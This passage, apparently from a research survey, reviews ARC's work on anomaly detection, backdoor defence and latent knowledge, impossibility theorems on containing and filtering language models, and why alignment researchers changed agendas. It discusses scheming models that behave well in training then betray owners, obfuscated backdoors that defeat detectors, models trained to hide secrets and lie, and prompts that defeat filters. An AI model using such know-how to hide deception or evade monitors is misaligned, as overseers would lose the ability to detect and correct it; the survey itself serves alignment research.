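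### Heuristic arguments

Few people expect to prove much about why a large neural network behaves as it does, so ARC wanted a kind of explanation weaker than a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* borrows one from number theory. When mathematicians know how likely two events are but not how they are related, they can presume the events are independent, multiply the probabilities, and correct the result whenever they find a connection.

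The paper's main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability 7.85%. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true about 0.62% of the time, which gives roughly 6,160 pairs. But the two are connected:

1. Every prime above 2 is odd. If x is odd, so is x + 2, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 12,320.
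2. No prime above 3 is a multiple of 3. That makes x + 2 a multiple of 3 half the time, instead of a third of the time, and lowers the estimate to 9,240.
3. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes lower it to about 8,140.

The true number is 8,169. The argument can be revised, however. Its first step also predicts about 6,160 pairs of primes that differ by 1. Pointing out that one number in each pair is even reduces the estimate to a single pair, 2 and 3.

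The paper lists six properties that a heuristic estimator should have if it is to weigh such arguments well. For example, its estimates should respect proofs and should not change when someone repeats an argument or adds an irrelevant one. In 2022 its authors knew of no program with all six.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, 2022) described how such explanations might help with the diamond. The method starts with situations in which nobody has tampered with the cameras and finds why the predictor's videos show a diamond. The reason might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. In a new situation, the method checks whether the diamond appears for the same reason. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation fails because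 the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

Anomaly detection was meant to avoid the human simulator, which did well in training because reporters were scored on their answers. It requires only a set of clean examples and a way to tell one mechanism from another. It trains no reporter, and people do not need to understand the predictor's concepts.

A real explanation would have many parts, and a few of the examples might involve tampering. Suppose the diamond appears safe 70% of the time because nobody tried to steal it, 29.9% because the lock held, and 0.1% for some other reason. If the owners are confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.5% of cases, the first two reasons must be legitimate, but the third might not be. The method therefore flags any new case that depends on the third reason, even if that reason is harmless.

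Christiano considered another kind of false alarm more serious, in which the diamond is safe for an unusual reason. This could happen if the training examples included no attempted robberies and the AI later stopped one with a clever new defence. One possible remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate both give normal readings for the same reason, that the diamond is there, whereas a robber has to fool each separately. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

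David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubted that anomaly detection would catch a scheming AI. An AI that behaves well in training because this helps it gain power may later betray its owners for the same reason, so a detector might find nothing unusual. By 2026, according to Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner", and nobody had managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

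### What ARC proved about backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on a secret trigger and almost nowhere else. Christiano had recommended backdoors as a clean test of anomaly detection, and *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into a game. An attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no to every input. The attacker then learns a randomly drawn trigger and builds a second function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the first on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which.

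A defender with unlimited computing time loses with a probability of about ε × d, ignoring a constant factor. Here ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the allowed functions can label in every possible combination. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, the defender loses about one game in 10,000. The defender learns a new function from a small sample of the original function's outputs and uses it to predict the output for the suspicious input. The sample will probably contain nothing the attacker changed, so the prediction usually matches the original function. Repeating this several times and taking a majority vote makes the prediction more reliable.

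Defenders with limited time can use the same strategy whenever the functions are easy to learn. But Christiano and colleagues also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the attacker may use any circuit of reasonable size. The attacker scrambles both functions with an obfuscator, a program that rewrites code so that nobody can tell apart two versions with the same behaviour.

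The paper treats backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well only when its inputs look like training. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in the proof, though trained networks could be hard to interpret in a looser sense. The learning strategy is also weak here, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred defences that examine how a function reaches its answer.

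The one good example was decision trees, which answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching one that is 30 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit behind a long series of questions, so the defender can check for one by counting the questions.

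The impossibility theorem assumes that the defender sees only the finished function. Detection would be easy for someone who had seen the secret key the attacker used to build it. In response to the theorem, ARC now plans to remove that limit on the defender by monitoring a model throughout training and recording each new structure as it forms. Nobody has shown that this is enough.

### Rare outputs and the no-coincidence conjecture

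A model that causes a disaster once in a billion uses will pass almost any test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether such small probabilities could be estimated without waiting for the event to occur. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and chose output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, then allowed each estimation method as much computation as 65,536 runs.

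Importance sampling did best, followed by a method based on the presumption of independence, and both beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output likely, samples those more often, and gives each one less weight to compensate. The second method splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine any first part with any second part. This turns the 65,536 samples into more than four billion artificial ones.

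Wu and Hilton remained more interested in the second approach because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the event. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reported that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of zero. The second approach tended to overestimate because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be.

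All of this work assumes that surprising behaviour has an explanation to find. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states one version of this assumption as a conjecture about reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a different string of the same length. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases is about 1,000, and the probability of none is around e^−1,000. A circuit with none must therefore have some special structure. For instance, it might flip every bit, so that inputs ending in zeros give outputs ending in ones.

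The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts every circuit with no such cases when given the right advice, which is reasonably short, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given. Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC has not proved the conjecture and suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with an extra assumption, a slightly weaker version implies much stronger ones. ARC wrote that it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false.

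### Matolcsi's obstacles and ARC's position in 2026

Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, gave the fullest account of the agenda's problems. A language model given "Barack" predicts "Obama", and nothing inside the model explains why, because the pairing is a fact about the training data. An explanation of the model therefore has to include some facts without further analysis. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can be one of them, the explanation is useless for safety, and Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts to allow.

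Matolcsi also worried about which facts an automatic search would pursue. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception. He ended up very sceptical of the full plan, though he thought it might produce useful techniques.

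ARC had meanwhile chosen a narrower goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling. Its matching sampling principle holds that whatever people can estimate by running a model on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well by analysing how the model works. The analysis may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Winer illustrates this with the numbers up to 2^30, each scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd. Suppose 1,000 of them are checked, and 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling then puts the average score at 0.04. A mechanistic estimate counts the unchecked numbers as balancing out, so it divides the surplus of 40 by all 2^30 numbers and gets almost zero. For AI systems, a mechanistic estimate would likewise not count good behaviour in tests as evidence about anything untested.

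ARC has made this work for one simple kind of network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running the network. The method calculates means, variances and more complicated statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling in theory and in practice. The guarantee in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) holds on average over random weights as the width grows, so it does not cover every network. ARC and AIcrowd are running a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve the method. According to AIcrowd, the existing methods break down as networks get deeper, and trained networks are the ultimate goal but "remarkably hard".

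In a 2026 reply under Matolcsi's post, ARC said that its answers had become bolder and easier to test. ARC now intends to explain everything that a model computes, and to accept only facts about the data it receives. It no longer searches for explanations of selected behaviours, so it does not have to decide which ones deserve effort, a distinction that Matolcsi could not draw. For a model with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to learn a single explanation of about the same size during training. This is a much more ambitious task than explaining selected behaviours.

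In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now ARC's executive director, says the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely to be right. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

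Even success would leave part of the original problem open. ARC wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate, which requires a mathematical definition of good and bad outcomes. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and notes that it will have to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good, which the human simulator failed to do.

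### Experiments on existing models

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for signs of truth in a model's internal activity without using human labels. It pairs each question answered "yes" with the same question answered "no". It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the activity, to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both near one half. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

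ARC had already argued that consistency is rarely enough to determine what is true. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that many features unrelated to truth satisfy this method's conditions equally well. For example, if half the questions end with "banana" and half with "shed", a probe that favours "yes" after "banana" and "no" after "shed" is perfectly consistent. In their experiments the method picked out such words, which suggests that it finds the most prominent feature, whether or not that feature is knowledge.

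Alex Mallen and colleagues, who trained the models that err when the name "Bob" appears, could check their probes against known answers. They trained the probes on truthful contexts from 12 datasets and applied them to Bob's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in the probe's training. An anomaly detector also flagged untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many more detectors on models of this kind. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none was reliable on all of them. These detectors look for unusual internal activity rather than using heuristic arguments, so they test ARC's goal but not its method.

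Mallen's result bears on which kind of reporter training tends to produce, a question that ARC's builder-and-breaker game left out. In truthful contexts, a probe could succeed by tracking either the truth or whatever the model was about to output, and most probes tracked the truth. But a well-informed person would also have given the correct answers, so a human simulator would have scored as well as an honest reporter, and the experiment does not distinguish the two.

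Later work on lie detection has the same limitation. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, with a false alarm rate of 1% on ordinary conversations. But existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie in Liars' Bench, a collection of more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from the same year. This happened especially when the transcript alone did not reveal that the model was lying, which is the situation most like the perfect fake in the vault.

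Also in 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret and deny knowing it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers could often expose the secret by writing the first words of a reply and letting the model continue. Adam Karvonen and colleagues came closer to ARC's reporter by training a language model to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's internal activity. The trained model could recover information that fine-tuning had added to another model, although its own training had included no fine-tuned models.

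The researchers in these studies knew the hidden facts, so they could score the results. ARC's counterexamples concern facts that no person can check, and Christiano wrote in 2022 that existing models did not pose hard instances of the problem. The experiments therefore measure how easily people can extract latent knowledge from current models, which is a different question from ARC's.

Researchers can imitate the harder case by training a model on labels from a supervisor who knows less than the researchers do. Burns and others at OpenAI did this in 2023, using a GPT-2-level model to supervise GPT-4. When the training method encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it typically performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. It therefore copied some, but far from all, of its supervisor's mistakes. However, GPT-4 had probably learned much of what it needed from text by people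 who knew the right answers, and no such text exists for facts that nobody knows.

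## Impossibility theorems about aligning language models, 2018 to 2026

The obstacles in shutdown, debate and latent knowledge each came up within a single research agenda. Since 2018, other researchers have published theorems about whether anyone can align or contain an AI system at all. Most of these theorems adapt a result from an older field, and each depends on one of four assumptions: that an AI can run any program, that training makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it, that safety filters have limited computing power, or that one score has to represent the values of many people.

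### Containment and certification

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. The proof follows the method behind Rice's theorem, using a program that runs a second program and does something harmful only if the second program halts.

The proof rules out only a checker that works for all programs. To apply it to a single AI system, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the world as input. They accepted that approximate checkers with a small error rate remain possible.

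Many press reports nevertheless presented the paper as proof that nobody can make advanced AI safe. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to predict particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Their reply is right about the theorem, but the assumption that an AI would run arbitrary programs looks less far-fetched than it did in 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run programs.

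*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposed designing systems so that the theorem does not apply. Developers could prove a few components aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. They could also require every system to halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each output. A separate judge program could then check each output and replace any bad one with a harmless default. The guarantee holds by construction, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is then the main difficulty.

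Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no certification method can be sound (it never passes a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and fast at once, although a method can have any two of these properties. For example, a method that passes every system is complete and fast. Agarwal concedes that undecidability does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have a fixed context length and finite precision. For these models, the argument relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of a standard neural network is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, no fast method works for every network.

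Agarwal also argues that a fast checker can test only finitely many inputs. The example is a toy system that outputs 1 for every number above some threshold and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. But a single test at 0.05 would distinguish them, and so would reading the threshold in the code. The argument therefore applies only to checkers that do not look inside the system and do not know which inputs to test. The three-way impossibility does not depend on this argument, because it already follows from the NP-completeness proof.

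Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagined a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and must block any that would perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. If a program opens the safe, a record of the run proves it. But no system of checkable evidence can clear every program that never opens the safe. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. A time limit on programs makes the question decidable, but a checker that is always right must then run for nearly the whole limit on some programs.

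Pérez-Acle does not conclude that gatekeeping is hopeless. A gatekeeper that may refuse some harmless programs could, for instance, admit only those that contain no command to open the safe, much as a type checker rejects some programs that would run without error. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs also suggested that the obstacle arises mainly with programs designed to cause it.

### Behaviour that training reduces but does not remove

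Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treated a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved source of text. Before any prompt, the bad source has a small weight α. A prompt shifts weight toward the source more likely to have produced it. Wolf and colleagues proved that if α is above zero and the sources differ enough, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as the bad source alone.

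Suppose the bad source's initial probability, α, is one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely under the bad source as under the good one. Each sentence then doubles the odds of the bad source, so the odds are about even after 20 sentences and about 1,000 to 1 after 30. If further training made the bad source a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need only ten more sentences. With some extra assumptions, Wolf and colleagues proved that opening instructions to behave well offer only limited protection. Generating several answers and choosing the best-behaved one does not guarantee good behaviour either.

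Removing the behaviour altogether would avoid the theorem, but training can hardly do that because language models normally give every possible text some probability. The mixture assumption is easier to question. A model that could produce a bad sentence need not contain a source that consistently produces bad sentences and remains distinguishable however long the text becomes. Wolf and colleagues did find some support for their account in experiments with LLaMA models, where prompts built by their method caused the predicted change in behaviour.

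The theorem covers models with fixed weights that people steer only through prompts. Wolf and colleagues left out representation engineering, in which developers alter a model's internal activity while it runs. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether filters could remove the harmful answers that remain after training. For every model and type of filter, the rate of harmful answers fell as the filters made more queries, then levelled off above zero. They suggested that removing the remaining harmful answers may require changing what a model can represent. However, they identified harmful answers by keywords, and some of the filters were quite simple, so the remaining rate may partly reflect the filters and the measure rather than a basic limit.

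### Filters outside the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that stronger filters can fail too. Under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell all harmful prompts from harmless ones. They proved a similar result for filters that check answers, even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The second result applies when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful, so it also limits what Melo and colleagues could expect of their judge program.

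Both results concern filters that do not have full access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues defend the assumption that a prompt filter is weaker than the model by arguing that developers would have to align a filter as capable as the model, and could then use that filter in the model's place. They concede that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way, but point out that attackers have exploited computer security weaknesses that once looked just as artificial. They conclude that developers cannot make a system safe by adding judgement from outside the model. The results do not rule out methods that examine the model's internal activity or train better judgement into it.

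Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapted Gödel's theorem to argue that no finite set of guardrails can stop every forbidden prompt, and recommended constantly searching for new attacks so that developers can update the guardrails. The advice is sensible, but the proof does not support the argument. It shows that a statement about the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt is unprovable, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length.

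### One score for many people

Even a system that reliably did as its designers intended would need a target, and people disagree about what it should be. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise a single score. Eckersley thought that Arrow's theorem might not apply to AI systems, which may be able to compare one person's preferences with another's. But some theorems in population ethics apply even if everyone's welfare is known exactly. One by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius combines four plausible judgements, which can be illustrated with welfare scores:

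1. Start with a population in which everyone scores 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding many people who score 1 does not make things worse.
2. If the added group is large enough, it would be at least as good for everyone in the enlarged population to score 2, because they would then be equal.
3. It would be better still if they all scored 3.
4. The original population is at least as good as any population, however large, in which everyone scores only 3.

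The first three judgements imply that the large population with scores of 3 is better than the original one, which contradicts the fourth. So no ranking of all populations can respect all four. Learning the ranking from human feedback does not help if the result is still a single score.

Eckersley proposed leaving some comparisons undecided, as Thornley later did for a different purpose. Eckersley proved that at least two must stay undecided, because if only one is, the others settle it. If someone suspends only the fourth judgement, for instance, the first three still imply that the large population is better. A system that leaves comparisons undecided also needs a rule for handling them, such as asking a person, and Eckersley found none of the available rules ideal.

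*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applied Arrow's theorem and related results to RLHF. Mishra concluded that no voting rule could align one system with everyone's values, and recommended that developers build systems for narrower groups of users and disclose how they combine people's ratings.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) treated the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to learn rewards from human preferences, as a voting rule. They proved that the model and broad generalisations of it fail basic requirements. One requirement is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should receive the higher learned reward.

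A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose that raters judge answers by adding up points for detail and humour, and that 60% of them care mostly about detail and the rest mostly about humour. In training, they compare answers that differ by one point of either detail or humour. The more detailed answer wins 60% of the time and the funnier one 40%, so the model learns weights of 0.41 and −0.41, the logarithms of the odds. It then has to score an answer with one extra point of detail and two of humour:

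| | Weight on detail | Weight on humour | Value of the extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who like detail (60%) | 1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Raters who like humour (40%) | −0.1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Learned reward | 0.41 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Average of the raters' weights | 0.56 | 0.34 | 1.24 |

Every rater prefers the new answer, but the learned reward gives it a lower score. The comparisons recorded which answers people chose but not how strongly they preferred them. The last row shows that a reward of the same simple form could have ranked the answers correctly, so the error comes from how the model combines the comparisons.

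Ge and colleagues responded by designing new rules that do meet such requirements. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes these as adapted from an existing rule in voting theory. A month before Ge and colleagues' work, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) had proposed that voting theory should guide how training handles disagreement, and others have since developed the idea. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that breaks the requirements less often than the standard method. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) starts from a goal, such as a limit on how much any group may lose, and derives a training procedure that meets it. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) found that a rule based on a sample of people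 and issues can generalise to the whole population, but that a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies.

### Two ways of reading the theorems

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites many of these theorems in support of its title claim. Großmann argues that alignment has no clear definition, because human values conflict and change, partly under AI's influence. Even with a fixed target, Großmann argues, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Nor would success be enough, because systems that each behave well can still do harm together or through their effects on society. For example, a system that sends more police to an area will record more crime there, and may respond by sending still more. Großmann therefore calls for more work on monitoring AI's effects on society and making institutions resilient.

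Großmann grants that people can solve narrow, well-specified alignment problems, and that the theorems describe worst cases. The argument for using them anyway is that a general guarantee has to cover the worst case, and that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion. This is a good reason not to rely on one safeguard, but it doesn't show that alignment is "not solvable". Großmann also objects that proposals for provably safe AI give guarantees only relative to a specification and a model of the world. The same is true of the proofs about the seL4 microkernel, which are still useful.

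Guo takes the opposite view, that an impossibility theorem can serve as a design specification. It must meet three conditions: designers can calculate where the limit lies from facts about the system, the theorem quantifies the performance lost by crossing it, and the theorem provides an alternative. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly derives the best result that any method could achieve with a given model and reward, so that developers can see how much room for improvement is left.

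Großmann uses the theorem of Wolf and colleagues to argue that developers cannot easily separate useful capabilities from harmful ones. If the mixture assumption holds, the theorem shows that making bad behaviour rarer cannot protect a model against every prompt. But it does not show that a whole system must fail, because developers can also monitor the model, alter its internal activity or limit what users can send it.

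The theorem does well at first on Guo's tests. Wolf and colleagues estimated the relevant quantities for real models, and could use them to calculate roughly how long a harmful prompt would need to be. Designers could then cap prompts below that length. In the example above, a cap of ten sentences would hold the weight of the bad source to about 0.1%. The theorem is useful as a warning, but such a cap isn't a safe rule, because the theorem shows that a prompt of a certain length is enough, not that every shorter one fails, and a single sentence might shift the odds far more than twofold. A cap would also prevent people from using models on long documents.

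The theorem of Ge and colleagues fits Guo's view better than that of Alfonseca and colleagues, because Ge and colleagues supplied a replacement for the rule that failed, while Alfonseca and colleagues did not quantify the downside of letting an AI run arbitrary programs. Guo's claim that every limit is also a design rule conflicts with Guo's own definition, which is meant to exclude negative results that offer no such rule.

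### Effects on the work of AI laboratories

There is no public evidence that any AI laboratory dropped or changed a project because of these theorems. RLHF remained a standard method after Ge and colleagues published. Work on filters also continued, and in January 2026, six months after the paper by Ball and colleagues appeared, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published what they called production-grade defences against attacks on language models. OpenAI funded research on democratic input to AI systems, but it had reported its lessons from that programme before Ge and colleagues published.

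CSER had warned that the popular reading of the containment theorem, if true, would require moving resources away from formal verification. Instead, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both expanded their formal verification work in 2026. The visible changes in research have been among theorists, especially those who now design voting rules for human feedback.

Laboratories may also have learned little from some of the theorems. Wolf and colleagues pointed out that ChatGPT's users were already demonstrating their result on a large scale by tricking it into misbehaving. Those attacks gave developers a reason to add safeguards even without a theorem.

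## Why researchers left these agendas

The effect of one theorem on a large laboratory is hard to detect because large laboratories have many reasons for what they do. The agendas on self-trust, shutdown, value inference, debate and latent knowledge involved far fewer people, and several of their leaders have publicly explained why they stopped or changed direction. They rarely mentioned a theorem. Their most common reason was that the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left, and it is unclear whether the negative results slowed it.

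### MIRI, 2017 to 2024

MIRI's work on self-trust and shutdown belonged to its first research agenda, Agent Foundations, published in 2014. In 2017 MIRI started a second programme. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* attributes this to recent changes in MIRI's view of the strategic landscape, and says that work on agent foundations would continue.

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described the new programme's aims but kept its technical details secret. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand and align from the start. The researchers tested their ideas by writing software, so MIRI could hire good engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician the older agenda needed. MIRI also had more money than before, and the speed of progress in machine learning alarmed many of its staff.

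Soares did not give the Löbian obstacle or the shutdown failures as reasons for the change. He listed MIRI's early statements of both problems among its contributions to the field. He also reported that, while working mainly on the new programme, he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of the tiling problem, which he planned to publish. His reason for moving to the new programme was evidently not that he thought the tiling problem was hopeless.

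In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* announced that the secret programme had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. MIRI gave up the programme partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares thought the field was working to a deadline, so a slow project should make way for one that might finish in time. Some of the staff left. MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year and decided that it did not need a formal fundraiser, so it did not end the programme for lack of money.

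With this announcement, MIRI was scaling back only the programme it had begun in 2017, not its work on agent foundations. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, although MIRI made no effort to expand it.

The third change took place in 2023. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of the staff expected. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in which the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Meanwhile, politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had gained some hope that governments would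 agree to stop frontier AI development. As the second reason suggests, people may leave a line of research because something else has started to look more promising, even if the research is going no worse than before.

In a footnote to Bourgon's post, a MIRI colleague named Lisa disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that the institute should do more empirical work and produce technical arguments for regulators and laboratories.

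The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) wrote in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available, because AI was advancing so fast. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways.

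At least some of the people who had worked on the agenda did not abandon it when MIRI did. Scott Garrabrant and others planned to continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reported in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding, but was returning to research anyway. Lack of money did not force MIRI's decision, since MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

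### OpenAI, ARC and METR

Barnes and Christiano reported the problem of obfuscated arguments in December 2020, and Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. He did not connect the two events when he explained his departure in his *AMA*, a public question session that spring. He said he had left largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. He said he had always expected to return to them, and would probably have moved sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. Irving had gone to DeepMind in 2019, so Christiano probably wanted to leave before the December report.

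Obfuscated arguments led Christiano and Barnes to turn away from debate experiments, as they wrote in the December report. This is the best-documented effect of a negative result in any of these agendas, because they stated the reason at the time and then acted on it. It explains why they changed topics, but Christiano changed employers for another reason.

Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021, saying that he was fairly optimistic about its theoretical work. Its first major report, at the end of that year, consisted largely of counterexamples to its own proposals for eliciting latent knowledge. Nobody seems to have left because of this. In early 2022 ARC had two researchers and wanted one or two more. *ARC is hiring!* recommended the report to applicants as probably the best way to understand ARC's work. ARC changed its approach later that year but continued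 to do theory.

Grant size does not explain why ARC continued and MIRI stopped. According to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, ARC had received just over $260,000 from the foundation Open Philanthropy by July 2022. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million in 2020 alone.

Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and ARC's theorists continued their work without him. He has since returned to ARC as executive director. He also advises the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to his profile page (*Paul Christiano*).

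Barnes had stopped working on debate by the spring of 2021 and later started a project at ARC to test language models for dangerous abilities. The project became an independent organisation, METR, in late 2023. Obfuscated arguments do not prevent researchers from measuring what a model can do, so the problem may have prompted Barnes's move. Barnes may also have moved because language models were becoming capable enough to need testing, and the move alone does not show which reason mattered more.

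### Armstrong and the Future of Humanity Institute

Stuart Armstrong kept working on value learning for years after he and Sören Mindermann proved that one cannot infer a person's values from their behaviour, even by favouring simpler explanations. In 2020 he was still at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. MIRI's review of that year lists his paper with DeepMind researchers on how agents can manipulate the process by which they learn a reward function, and when they cannot. It also lists his work on "model splintering", or what happens to an AI system's concepts when it encounters situations unlike its training data.

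In early 2022 Armstrong left FHI to co-found a company, Aligned AI, to work on this last problem. He said at the time that he had become more hopeful about solving alignment. In his new problem, many ways of extending a concept to new situations fit the same training data, just as many sets of values fit the same behaviour in the old one. He probably would not have chosen such a similar problem if the theorem had discouraged him.

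FHI closed in April 2024. Its staff blamed the university's bureaucracy, saying that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The closure ended one of the oldest centres for this kind of research, for reasons unrelated to any theorem. The closure came too late to explain Armstrong's departure, although the freeze had begun before he left.

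### Reasons for not joining

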